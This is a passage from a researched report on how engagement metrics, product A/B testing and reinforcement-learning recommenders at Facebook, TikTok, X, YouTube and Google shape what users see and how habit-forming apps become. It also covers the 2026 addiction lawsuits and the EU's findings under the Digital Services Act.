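*Learned Ranking Function*, a YouTube paper by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), reports that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou use hand-designed formulas of this general kind, with software searching for the best weights. Tencent's version adds up the logarithms of the predictions, so halving the chance of a rare action lowers a video's score as much as halving the chance of a common one, if their weights are equal. To judge whether its ranking is working, Tencent scores what users do, such as playing, liking and sharing videos. Zhang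 and colleagues set the value of each action by studying how it relates to the time people later spend in the app, so a share is worth more the longer sharers stay.

TikTok's formula became public in 2021, when Ben Smith of *The New York Times* obtained a leaked internal document. It contained a simplified score with four terms: the predicted chance of a like, the predicted chance of a comment, the expected playing time and the chance that the video plays at all. Each term is multiplied by its own value, but the document did not include those values. The stated purpose was to increase the number of daily users by improving retention and time spent.

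X, then still called Twitter, went further in 2023 and published its weights. A like was worth 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 75, and a report to moderators was worth −369. Rare actions need large weights to affect the total, so counting one reply as much as 27 likes does not necessarily show a strong preference for argument. Twitter's engineers said they had originally set the weights so that each predicted action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

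The code that X released in 2026 lacks these numbers, so outsiders can no longer work out how many likes a reply is worth. The code predicts fifteen reactions, including following the author, opening a photo and visiting a profile. Four of the fifteen are negative: "not interested", mute, block and report. TikTok's leaked formula had no terms for negative reactions, but it was a simplified version and may have left them out.

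### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

The fullest record of how a company chose such weights, and what its staff thought of the results, comes from the Facebook documents that the former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and their posts about their own lives were continuing a long decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, quotes a data scientist who admitted that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts from friends.

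In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being and said he expected time on Facebook to fall, but he did not mention the decline in engagement.

Metz's CNN report on the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points at launch. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. Replying to an event invitation was worth 15, though the *Journal* gives different figures for invitations. A comment, message or reshare that Facebook considered significant was worth 30. Facebook then reduced the points for interactions between people who weren't close, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

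Facebook had a little over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts the recipients would write. The points therefore measured both how meaningful people found an interaction and how much receiving it would influence them to post again.

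The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes a 2019 research note that says time spent looking at the feed rose. In surveys that summer, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined.

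### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The pattern also appeared among 13 other publishers and sites. This was only a correlation, as upsetting news can attract both clicks and angry comments regardless of how Facebook ranks posts.

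Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted too. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. The parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own behaviour, but the admission was also unflattering to them, and similar accounts came from several countries.

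The outside figures are less useful. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which may have contributed to the rise. Nieman Lab reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but conceded that this content might have increased without it.

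### What happened when Facebook cut the weights

Better evidence comes from Facebook's attempts to undo parts of the system. One part, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test the extension but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan, describes a month-long test to compare three limits in countries at risk of violence. The test would give 3 percent of users a limit on the speed of reshares, the depth of reshare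 chains or downstream MSI, and another 1 percent would be a control group.

Facebook took longer to change the weight it gave emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, reports that an emoji reaction counted as much as 5 likes in 2017, 4 in 2018 and 1.5 in 2020. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. In September 2020, the company cut the weight of anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall.

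The angry reaction may have received too much of the blame. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post* for singling it out when all five new reactions had the same extra weight. The *Post*'s own figures support the complaint. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At 5 points each, angry reactions would have earned about 2 billion points a week, against 55 billion for love. They could still lift the posts that attracted many of them, but an angry comment could earn 30 points, compared with 5 for the emoji, and the formula could not distinguish angry comments from kind ones.

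Other problems were engineering mistakes. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop could count as much as 15 likes. Live video could have a weight of 600, which Facebook cut to 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Scores also had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a handful reached a billion. So when Facebook halved the score of such a post because it looked harmful, the post stayed at the top of the feed.

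Facebook disputed the wider story. Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since the feed already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three versions before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to deal with it. *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) was the formal reply. In it Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. That is fair in general, but he did not discuss the ranking weights or say what harm the fixes would have done in this case.

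In August 2021 Facebook began putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) concludes from 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations that the changes made news less visible. To separate the algorithm's effect from other causes, the researchers checked whether publishers had started posting less and whether reactions to non-news posts had also fallen.

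The Facebook case is good evidence that the weights changed what people saw, fairly good evidence that they changed what publishers and political parties wrote, and weak evidence that they changed users. One employee wrote that the feed had polarised their mother, but we can't tell from the leaked weights whether it polarised her or anyone else.

### When behaviour misreports what people want

All these systems rely on the assumption that people do more of what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, examines what happens if they don't. In their model, a platform tries to make its users as happy as possible but can observe only their behaviour. The users have inconsistent preferences, meaning that what they choose on impulse may differ from what they want on reflection.

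A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a person uses judgement to decide whether to keep an app but stops scrolling on impulse. An evening's session gives them 10 units of enjoyment, minus 0.2 units for each minute because they could have spent it on something else. A 20-minute session is worth 10 − 4, or 6. The platform could raise sessions to 30 minutes by offering better videos, which raise the enjoyment to 14 and make the session worth 8. It could also make the feed harder to put down without improving it, in which case the log would show the same 30 minutes but the session would be worth 4.

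If the platform keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions grow to 40 minutes and then 50, and every A/B test that measures minutes shows an improvement. But a 50-minute session is worth nothing to the user, and if sessions get a little longer, the user deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where engagement rises steadily until users go "cold turkey". They also find that whether more engagement makes users better off depends on which qualities of the content the platform changes to get it.

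The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how many people are in this position. It also doesn't involve any change in taste, since the person in the example wants the same things throughout. But it weakens one common defence of ranked feeds. In a 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", quoted in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a Facebook employee wrote that use drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. People may be using Facebook less because the feed got worse or because it became easier to leave, and the drop in use doesn't show which.

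The employee's own answer was "probably", but with a concern that would not show up in engagement figures. A good ranking hides posts from people a user doesn't care about, so there is no drawback to adding them as friends. A friend request then no longer means "I care about you", only that the person might post something interesting one day. The employee thought this discouraged people from sharing personal news, though colleagues disagreed in the comments.

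### Asking users as well as watching them

YouTube came to accept that "not all watchtime is equal", and began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict how the rest would have responded. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model's accuracy. YouTube ranks videos using the predicted ratings along with clicks, watch time, shares and likes.

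This improves the target, but it is still a prediction based on the people who choose to fill in surveys. Satisfaction also has limits as a goal. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore pays people to assess the quality of videos, trains software on their judgements and demotes videos they consider misleading, even when viewers rate them highly. This needn't reduce engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

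Surveys have since become more important to YouTube's ranking. Wu and colleagues report that YouTube replaced its hand-designed ranking formula with a learned one that mainly optimises a measure of long-term user satisfaction. The first version raised that measure by 0.21 percent, plus or minus 0.17 points. In 2026 a YouTube director named Beaupré told an interviewer that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", according to PPC Land. He gave the example of a viewer who stays to the end of a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. He also said that each signal's importance varies from person to person, so YouTube has no single list of weights to publish.

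Companies mean different things by satisfaction. Tencent's paper also has "long-term user satisfaction" in its title, but its measure consists of playing time, likes, shares and similar actions, valued by how they relate to time later spent in the app. A person who stayed up scrolling and regretted it would count as satisfied. To test whether a ranking gives people what they want, researchers need a measure that the ranking doesn't use. Smitha Milli and colleagues later obtained one on X by asking users about the posts in their feeds.

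## How product experiments and growth goals selected for habit

Much of what keeps people in an app lies outside the ranking model. Autoplay starts the next video by itself, infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the reader nears the bottom of a feed, and push notifications make the phone buzz when a friend posts. Product teams constantly make decisions about features like these, and they rely heavily on A/B tests to do so.

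### The loop outside the model

A team proposes a change, such as a red badge that counts unread messages. The company runs an A/B test on a small share of its users for a week or two. If the chosen metric goes up, everyone gets the badge, and the next test starts from the version that includes it. Changes to ranking, including Facebook's points for comments and reshares, go through the same process.

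Small gains in time spent can add up to a large one, even when no single product change looks like an attempt to alter anyone's habits. If a company adopts 200 changes in a year and each raises time spent by 0.1 percent, people end the year spending 22 percent more time in the app, provided the gains last and don't overlap.

A test also doesn't show why a change worked. Suppose a company ships changes that raise time spent, and half of its proposals improve what people see while the other half make the app harder to put down. If 10 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second raise time spent, three quarters of the changes that reach users will make the app harder to put down. These rates are made up, and the real ones could be the other way round. Either way, the mix that reaches users depends on the success rates, whatever the engineers intended.

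Product experiments can select for habit even if every model in the product is myopic, scoring each choice only by the immediate response. The experiments measure use over days or weeks, so a design that brings people back tomorrow can win even though no model was trained to look that far ahead. In one simulation, a myopic learner did not act on an incentive to influence users by itself, but adding an outer training loop was enough to reveal that incentive.

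The choice of metric and the length of the test therefore both matter. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper on Microsoft's website, gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People search more because they have to try again, so the engine's share of all searches rises. Later, some of them give up and leave. A company that judged the change by search volume in a short test would adopt it. The paper's ideal is a metric that a short test can measure and that also predicts long-term value.

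A short test of notifications measures how many people open the app when the phone buzzes, but it ends before the slower effects appear. It can overstate the value of notifications to the company because some users get annoyed and turn them off in the third month. It can also understate that value because other users are by then opening the app without being prompted.

### How Google measured the effect of ads on later clicks

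Google faced a version of this problem with its search ads, because showing more ads earns more money straight away. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, write ad revenue as a product of four terms:

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

Suppose a site has a million sessions with two ads each, users click 1 percent of the ads, and advertisers pay $1 per click. The site earns $20,000. It then doubles the number of ads. The extra ads are less relevant, so the click rate drops to 0.8 percent, but revenue still rises to $32,000 and the test looks like a clear success. Over the next few months, users learn that the ads are rarely worth looking at. If the click rate falls to 0.6 percent and sessions fall to 800,000, revenue drops to $19,200, less than the site earned at the start.

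In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) set out to measure how users' willingness to click on ads changes with experience on Google's search page. They call a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't solve the problem. The direct effect of showing different ads is much larger than the effect of learning, and it changes with the season and with every update to the ad system. If the gap in clicks between two groups grows from 20 to 22 percent by December, the cause may be users learning to ignore the ads, or it may be Christmas shopping. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a statistical model, according to their summary of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, so they changed the design of the experiment instead.

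Their first design adds a post-period. One group of users sees the new ads for several months while another sees the usual ones, and then both groups see the same ads. Engineers call a comparison of two identically treated groups an A/A test and normally use it to find faults in their equipment, but here it isolates what users learned from the earlier ads. If the first group now clicks 0.95 percent of ads and the second clicks 1 percent, the earlier months have made the first group 5 percent less willing to click. The researchers also compared the groups before the experiment to check that they started out alike.

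That design gives no results until the experiment is over. The second design, called cookie-day after the browser files that Google used to tell users apart, gives results along the way. One group sees the new ads every day. A second group also sees the new ads, but Google picks its members anew each day from a large pool of people who almost always see the usual ads. Only the first group is used to the new ads, so the difference between the two groups' click rates on a given day shows how much the first group has learned so far.

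Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well:

change after time t = final change × (1 − e^(−λt))

Here λ is the learning rate. If half of the final change happens in the first month, users will have gone through only about 29 percent of it by the end of a two-week test and 88 percent after three months.

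People became more willing to click ads after seeing or clicking good ones, and less willing after poor ones. Quality here meant how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. The researchers used this relationship to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, though they had few cases because each took about three months. They found the effects of changes to the page's appearance much harder to predict.

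People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, which could bias the results. The researchers answer that there is no reason to expect such a bias to follow ad quality so closely. They also ran checks in which no effect should have appeared, and others in which a larger dose should have had a larger effect. This answer seems good, though the measurements are averages over large groups and can't show how any one person changed.

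In the post-period, both groups saw the same selection of ads, so the remaining difference was in the people. That difference is therefore evidence of influence on users, not just of a different page. The change was limited to how they responded to search ads, but a company had measured it at scale by 2015.

### Why Google cut its ads

In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Suppose two ads are worth 2.0 and 2.5 cents per showing. The second would normally win. But if it leads to a disappointing page that costs Google 0.8 cents in later clicks, it is worth only 1.7 cents and should lose.

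The effects on smartphones were strong, so Google reduced the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, and that some other websites carrying Google's ads made similar cuts. A later blog post, also called *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), concludes more generally that showing fewer ads can reduce revenue in the short run but increase it in the long run.

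Google measured its long-term influence on people and then showed them fewer ads. This is a counterexample to the idea that a longer time horizon must make a system more exploitative. But the learned behaviour was costing Google money, which gave it a reason to show fewer ads. The same kind of experiment would detect a new habit if people kept opening an app after its maker stopped sending them extra notifications, and a team with a target for daily users would call that a success.

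Measuring long-term effects also doesn't always favour showing fewer ads. Yan and colleagues repeated Google's design on LinkedIn's mobile feed, where the minimum gap between ads was normally set to 6. They tried gaps from 3 to 9, with about a million members at each setting, and kept ad quality the same. After three months, members who saw more ads had become less likely to click them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and more ads still brought in more revenue. Less active members changed the most. Many of the effects were still growing at the time of the report, so three months may have been too short.

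Some companies now aim directly for return visits. In a 2022 Google paper, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues use return visits to measure long-term user experience, though they acknowledge that these capture only one aspect of it. Return visits, like minutes of viewing, don't distinguish enjoyment from habit.

### How much phone use comes from habit

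The best estimate of how much of this is habit comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones. An app installed on the phones recorded an average of about two and a half hours a day spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The economists offered a random group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. If people had been responding only to the money, their use should have gone straight back up. The lasting drop suggests that using the apps less makes people want to use them less, and presumably the reverse.

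Another randomly chosen group got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. They had no financial incentive to set limits, yet the tool reduced their app use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. A person with perfect self-control would not need such a tool.

The economists put these results into a model of how people choose, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or about 48 minutes a day. This roughly measures the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues described in theory, where people scroll for longer than they would choose to on reflection. The estimate depends on the model, whereas the changes in minutes come directly from the experiment. The study also took place during the first months of the Covid pandemic, among people who answered an advertisement for a study of phone use.

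By the same estimate, over two thirds of the time people spent on these apps had nothing to do with poor self-control. The experiment treated each app as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the habit comes from autoplay, the ranking, or people's friends being there.

### What the trials of 2026 heard

In 2026, American juries and judges began to consider whether companies had deliberately or carelessly built products that create these habits. Thousands of lawsuits make some version of this claim, and most are about children.

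The first case to reach a verdict in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they argued made people use the apps for longer and less intentionally. On March 25, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and by YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

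In June the judge refused Meta and Google's request to throw out the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July, and their appeals were still pending in late October.

The verdict is about one person. A jury weighed her history, her use of two companies' products and the advice the companies did or didn't give, and decided that both companies were partly to blame. It did not estimate how often autoplay has this effect, because the case did not require it.

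The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was less about habit, though commentators often mention the two verdicts together. According to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of its platforms and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental harm. In August a judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million towards state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). The two sums total $942 million, which Meta earned in less than six days at its 2025 profit rate of about $60 billion a year.

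The next big trial opened in federal court in Oakland in August. Four states accused Meta of designing its platforms to hook children and of hiding the risks to their mental health. Their first important witness was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta. He testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of measures to protect children (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). He also said that Meta designed its products around the length and frequency of visits, even where this harmed users' mental health (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He told the court that the company earns nothing from people once they stop using its products.

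Béjar's insider account describes the loop outside the model, in which Meta decided what to keep by measuring time and frequency of use. He has criticised Meta for years and is not a neutral witness. But TikTok's leaked ranking document also listed retention and time spent as the way to increase daily users, so such goals are not unique to Meta, and he is not the only source for them.

The states' case grew out of an investigation that followed the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 reports on Meta's own research on teenagers. In one internal presentation, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The presentation shows that Meta had asked about this harm and knew that girls reported it. It is weaker evidence of Instagram's actual effects, because the girls were judging the cause of their own feelings and Meta had no comparison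 group that went without the app.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending the company's record when the trial ended. On August 26 the states announced a settlement in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The Associated Press describes it as worth $17 billion, about a month of Meta's revenue, and covering 47 states. ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026) later gave the figures as up to $18 billion and 48 states.

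The design changes may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, add pauses during use, and stop sending them push notifications during weekday school hours. It also agreed to limit "like" counts, check ages more reliably and give parents better controls. A Meta spokesperson said young users would have no access at night.

The settlement's terms restrict particular features and hours, but not the metric Meta uses to choose its next feature. Meta's teams could therefore go on testing for time spent in anything the settlement doesn't cover.

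A second Los Angeles trial, due to start in the autumn, ended before the jury was complete. Two teenage girls said that notifications, view counts and "Snapstreaks", Snapchat's count of the consecutive days on which two friends have messaged each other, had worsened their mental health. Jury selection began on October 28, and Snap settled with both girls on November 2, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Snap was the last defendant to settle, after Meta, Alphabet and TikTok.

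Both of these later cases settled, so neither produced a verdict and the evidence was left unexamined. The companies have run many of the experiments that would best show how their features affect users. If Meta has ever turned off a feature for a random group of teenagers and measured how much they used the app a month later, that result would be better evidence of the feature's effect than any witness's memory.

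### The companies' defence and the problem of speech

Meta argues that many things shape a young person's mental health. In the autumn case it said that one plaintiff had used TikTok far more than Instagram or Facebook, and that her personal circumstances were a substantial factor in her difficulties. This is a reasonable point about any single case, which is why experiments on large groups are more informative than individual histories. But it isn't a defense against the charge that Meta chose its designs by how much they increased use. Meta also points to more than ten years of work on protections for teenagers.

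The other companies mostly say they are different. YouTube told the first Los Angeles jury that it isn't a social media platform. Snap said its app opens to a camera rather than a feed, and that it doesn't rank what other people post. Neither distinction helps much against a complaint about autoplay or streaks, which can build a habit without friends or ranking.

A more serious objection concerns free speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The plaintiffs avoided this protection by suing over design, and lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly asked during the trial whether the evidence was about content. Some critics of Meta share the concern. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" that put growth metrics ahead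 of safety, but still warns readers to think about what they are cheering for.

The effects of a design are hard to separate from the content it delivers, since autoplay holds nobody's attention if the next video is dull. A design harms people partly through posts, which are other people's speech. If courts make companies pay for harm that design and posts cause together, the cheapest response may be to remove lawful posts that might upset someone. Smaller sites, which can't afford a trial, would have the most reason to do this.

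An experiment can partly separate the effects of design from those of content. A company can turn autoplay off for a random half of its users and offer both halves the same videos, so that any difference in viewing time is an effect of the design. Whether the extra viewing did any harm, though, may well depend on what the person watched. The speech objection is therefore weakest against claims about compulsive use and strongest against claims about depression or self-harm. Many of these lawsuits make both kinds of claim.

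### What the European Union has found so far

European regulators have approached the same designs through the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The regulators don't need to show that a feature injured a particular child.

In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission reasoned that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" people with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission wants TikTok to change the design and could otherwise fine the company up to 6 percent of its parent's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

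Facebook and Instagram received a similar preliminary finding in July. According to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta must disable both features or risk fines of up to $12 billion. The main terms of the US settlement did not cover these features, at least as the Associated Press described them.

In another provisional finding on November 6, the Commission said that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk that the ranking of its "For You" feed draws people into rabbit holes, where they see more and more of the same harmful material. It was mainly concerned about young users and vulnerable adults. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct control over what they see.

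None of these cases has reached a final decision, and TikTok must now formally reply to the latest finding. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes the case but thinks the law works too slowly, because it starts with platforms' reports on their own risks and leaves regulators to prove that they fall short. Dittmer, who draws on Amnesty International's research and campaigning against TikTok's feed, wants the EU to set binding design standards and make companies prove that they meet them. She also wants feeds based on people's stated preferences, and an end to autoplay and infinite scroll.

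A ban on those two features would be easy to check, but it would leave the testing process in place, and a company that still picked designs by time spent would soon test features the ban didn't cover. Requiring companies to publish the results of long experiments, including how people behave after a feature is switched off, would be harder to write into law but would come closer to addressing the cause.

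## How recommenders were trained to plan across visits

Platforms can use product experiments to choose changes that increase return visits, even when the ranking model considers only a user's immediate response. From about 2018, YouTube and other platforms began training the models themselves to take users' later behavior into account. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which treats recommendation as a series of linked choices.

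In a recommender trained with reinforcement learning (RL), the state is what the system knows about the user, mainly a history of what they watched and skipped. The action is what the system shows, and the reward is the engagement that follows. Each action can lead to a new state, because watching a video adds to the history and may also change the person. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

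Suppose video A brings 10 minutes of viewing now and 1 minute at the next visit, while video B brings 6 minutes now and 8 at the next visit. A myopic system picks A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

A: 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

B: 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2

A system that plans ahead therefore picks B. The result depends on the discount factor, and below about 0.57 A would win again.

These totals are the videos' long-term value (LTV), the future engagement expected to follow from showing an item now. Nobody knows the 8 minutes in advance, so the system has to estimate them from what people did after watching similar videos. They also depend on what the system shows at the next visit.

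### Why companies wanted to look further ahead

The companies said they trained recommenders to plan across visits because optimizing for immediate engagement rewards the wrong content. The Google paper *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) describes "manipulative, provocative or distracting" content that raises engagement at first but lowers it later. It calls this content "chocolate" and uses "kale" for content that attracts less engagement at first but makes people use the service more over time.

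In the model, each user has a satisfaction between 0 and 1, which kale slowly raises and chocolate slowly lowers. Engagement is proportional to satisfaction. Suppose a fully satisfied user would spend 10 minutes on a chocolate item and 6 on a kale item. At a satisfaction of 0.5, the user would spend 5 minutes on chocolate and 3 on kale, so a system that maximizes immediate engagement serves chocolate. Under one choice of the model's settings, constant chocolate eventually lowers satisfaction to 0.27, and the user spends 2.7 minutes on each item. Constant kale raises satisfaction to 0.73, and the user spends 4.4 minutes on each item.

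But the best policy in the model mixes kale and chocolate. It recommends kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when satisfaction is above a certain level. A system that maximised long-term engagement would win back unhappy users with good content and then use up some of that goodwill.

Such a policy is also hard to learn from real data. Mladenov and colleagues cite Google's finding that people's willingness to click ads changes over months, and estimate that a recommender's influence can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Any one recommendation has a tiny effect compared with the noise in people's behaviour. They wrote in 2019 that the best existing methods could handle only very short horizons. They proposed repeating the same kind of recommendation for a while so that its small effects add up to something measurable.

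### How SlateQ puts a value on a page of videos

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes SlateQ, a method tested on YouTube's homepage. The homepage shows several videos at once, called a slate. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 videos from 1,000 candidates, so no system could learn a separate value for every slate.

SlateQ avoids this with two assumptions. The user watches at most one video from each slate, and the videos they ignore have no effect on them. The value of a slate is then an average of the values of its videos:

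value of slate = Σ P(i) × LTV(i)

P(i) is the chance that the user picks video i from that slate, and LTV(i) is the long-term value if they do. If a user would pick A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, the slate is worth 0.6 × 10.9 + 0.4 × 13.2, or 11.8. YouTube already had a model that predicted clicks, so it only needed to learn the LTV of each video.

The training data are pairs of consecutive homepage visits. Suppose the log shows that someone clicked B, watched for 6 minutes and later returned to a new slate. The software computes a label for B, which is the number that the network should have predicted:

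label = engagement now + γ × Σ P(j) × LTV(j)

The sum covers the videos on the new slate and uses the network's estimates of their LTV. If that slate has two videos the user is equally likely to pick, with estimates of 6 and 10, the sum is 8 and the label is 13.2. Training then moves the network's estimate for B towards 13.2. The estimates of 6 and 10 already include visits after that one, so information about later visits passes back one visit at a time, and YouTube doesn't have to wait months to train the model. The estimates come from a copy of the network that the software updates only occasionally, because otherwise every adjustment to the network would also change the label.

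Users return after very different lengths of time, so the live system discounted later viewing by the time elapsed rather than by the number of visits. If γ is 0.9 per day and the user comes back after a week, minutes watched on that visit count for 48 percent of their full value. B is then worth 9.8 and A 10.5, so the system picks A. The same two videos can rank differently for a daily user and a weekly one.

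### The three-week test on YouTube

Ie and colleagues replaced the estimate of immediate engagement in YouTube's production ranking model with an estimate of long-term value (LTV). They kept the other predictions in the formula and the network's structure and inputs. The production model was highly tuned, which made it a hard baseline to beat. The comparison isolated the effect of the change unusually well, because the main difference between the two groups was how far into the future they estimated engagement.

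For three weeks, a small share of users got the new version and spent more time per session than the control group. The difference was consistent and statistically significant, but the text shows its size only as a line on a chart, without a number. It also gives no values for the discount factor, the time scale or the maximum number of days, so readers can't tell whether the system was planning a day or a month ahead.

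The paper treats engagement as a form of satisfaction and does not report a separate measure of satisfaction. The test is therefore evidence that counting later engagement produces more engagement. It provides much less evidence about whether users were happier with what they watched.

### Learning from other recommenders' logs

YouTube also used RL to help build the shortlist of videos for its ranking model. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that gives every video a probability of being recommended. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that raises the probability of choices followed by high reward. If one video led to three times as much reward as another, the algorithm pushes its probability up three times as hard. The model counted reward over the next 4 to 10 hours, so it planned less than a day ahead.

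Most of its training data came from other recommenders. Suppose an old system showed a poor video 90 percent of the time and a better one 10 percent, and the better one earns five times the reward. Plain REINFORCE, trained on that system's log, would end up showing the poor video 64 percent of the time because the log contains it so often.

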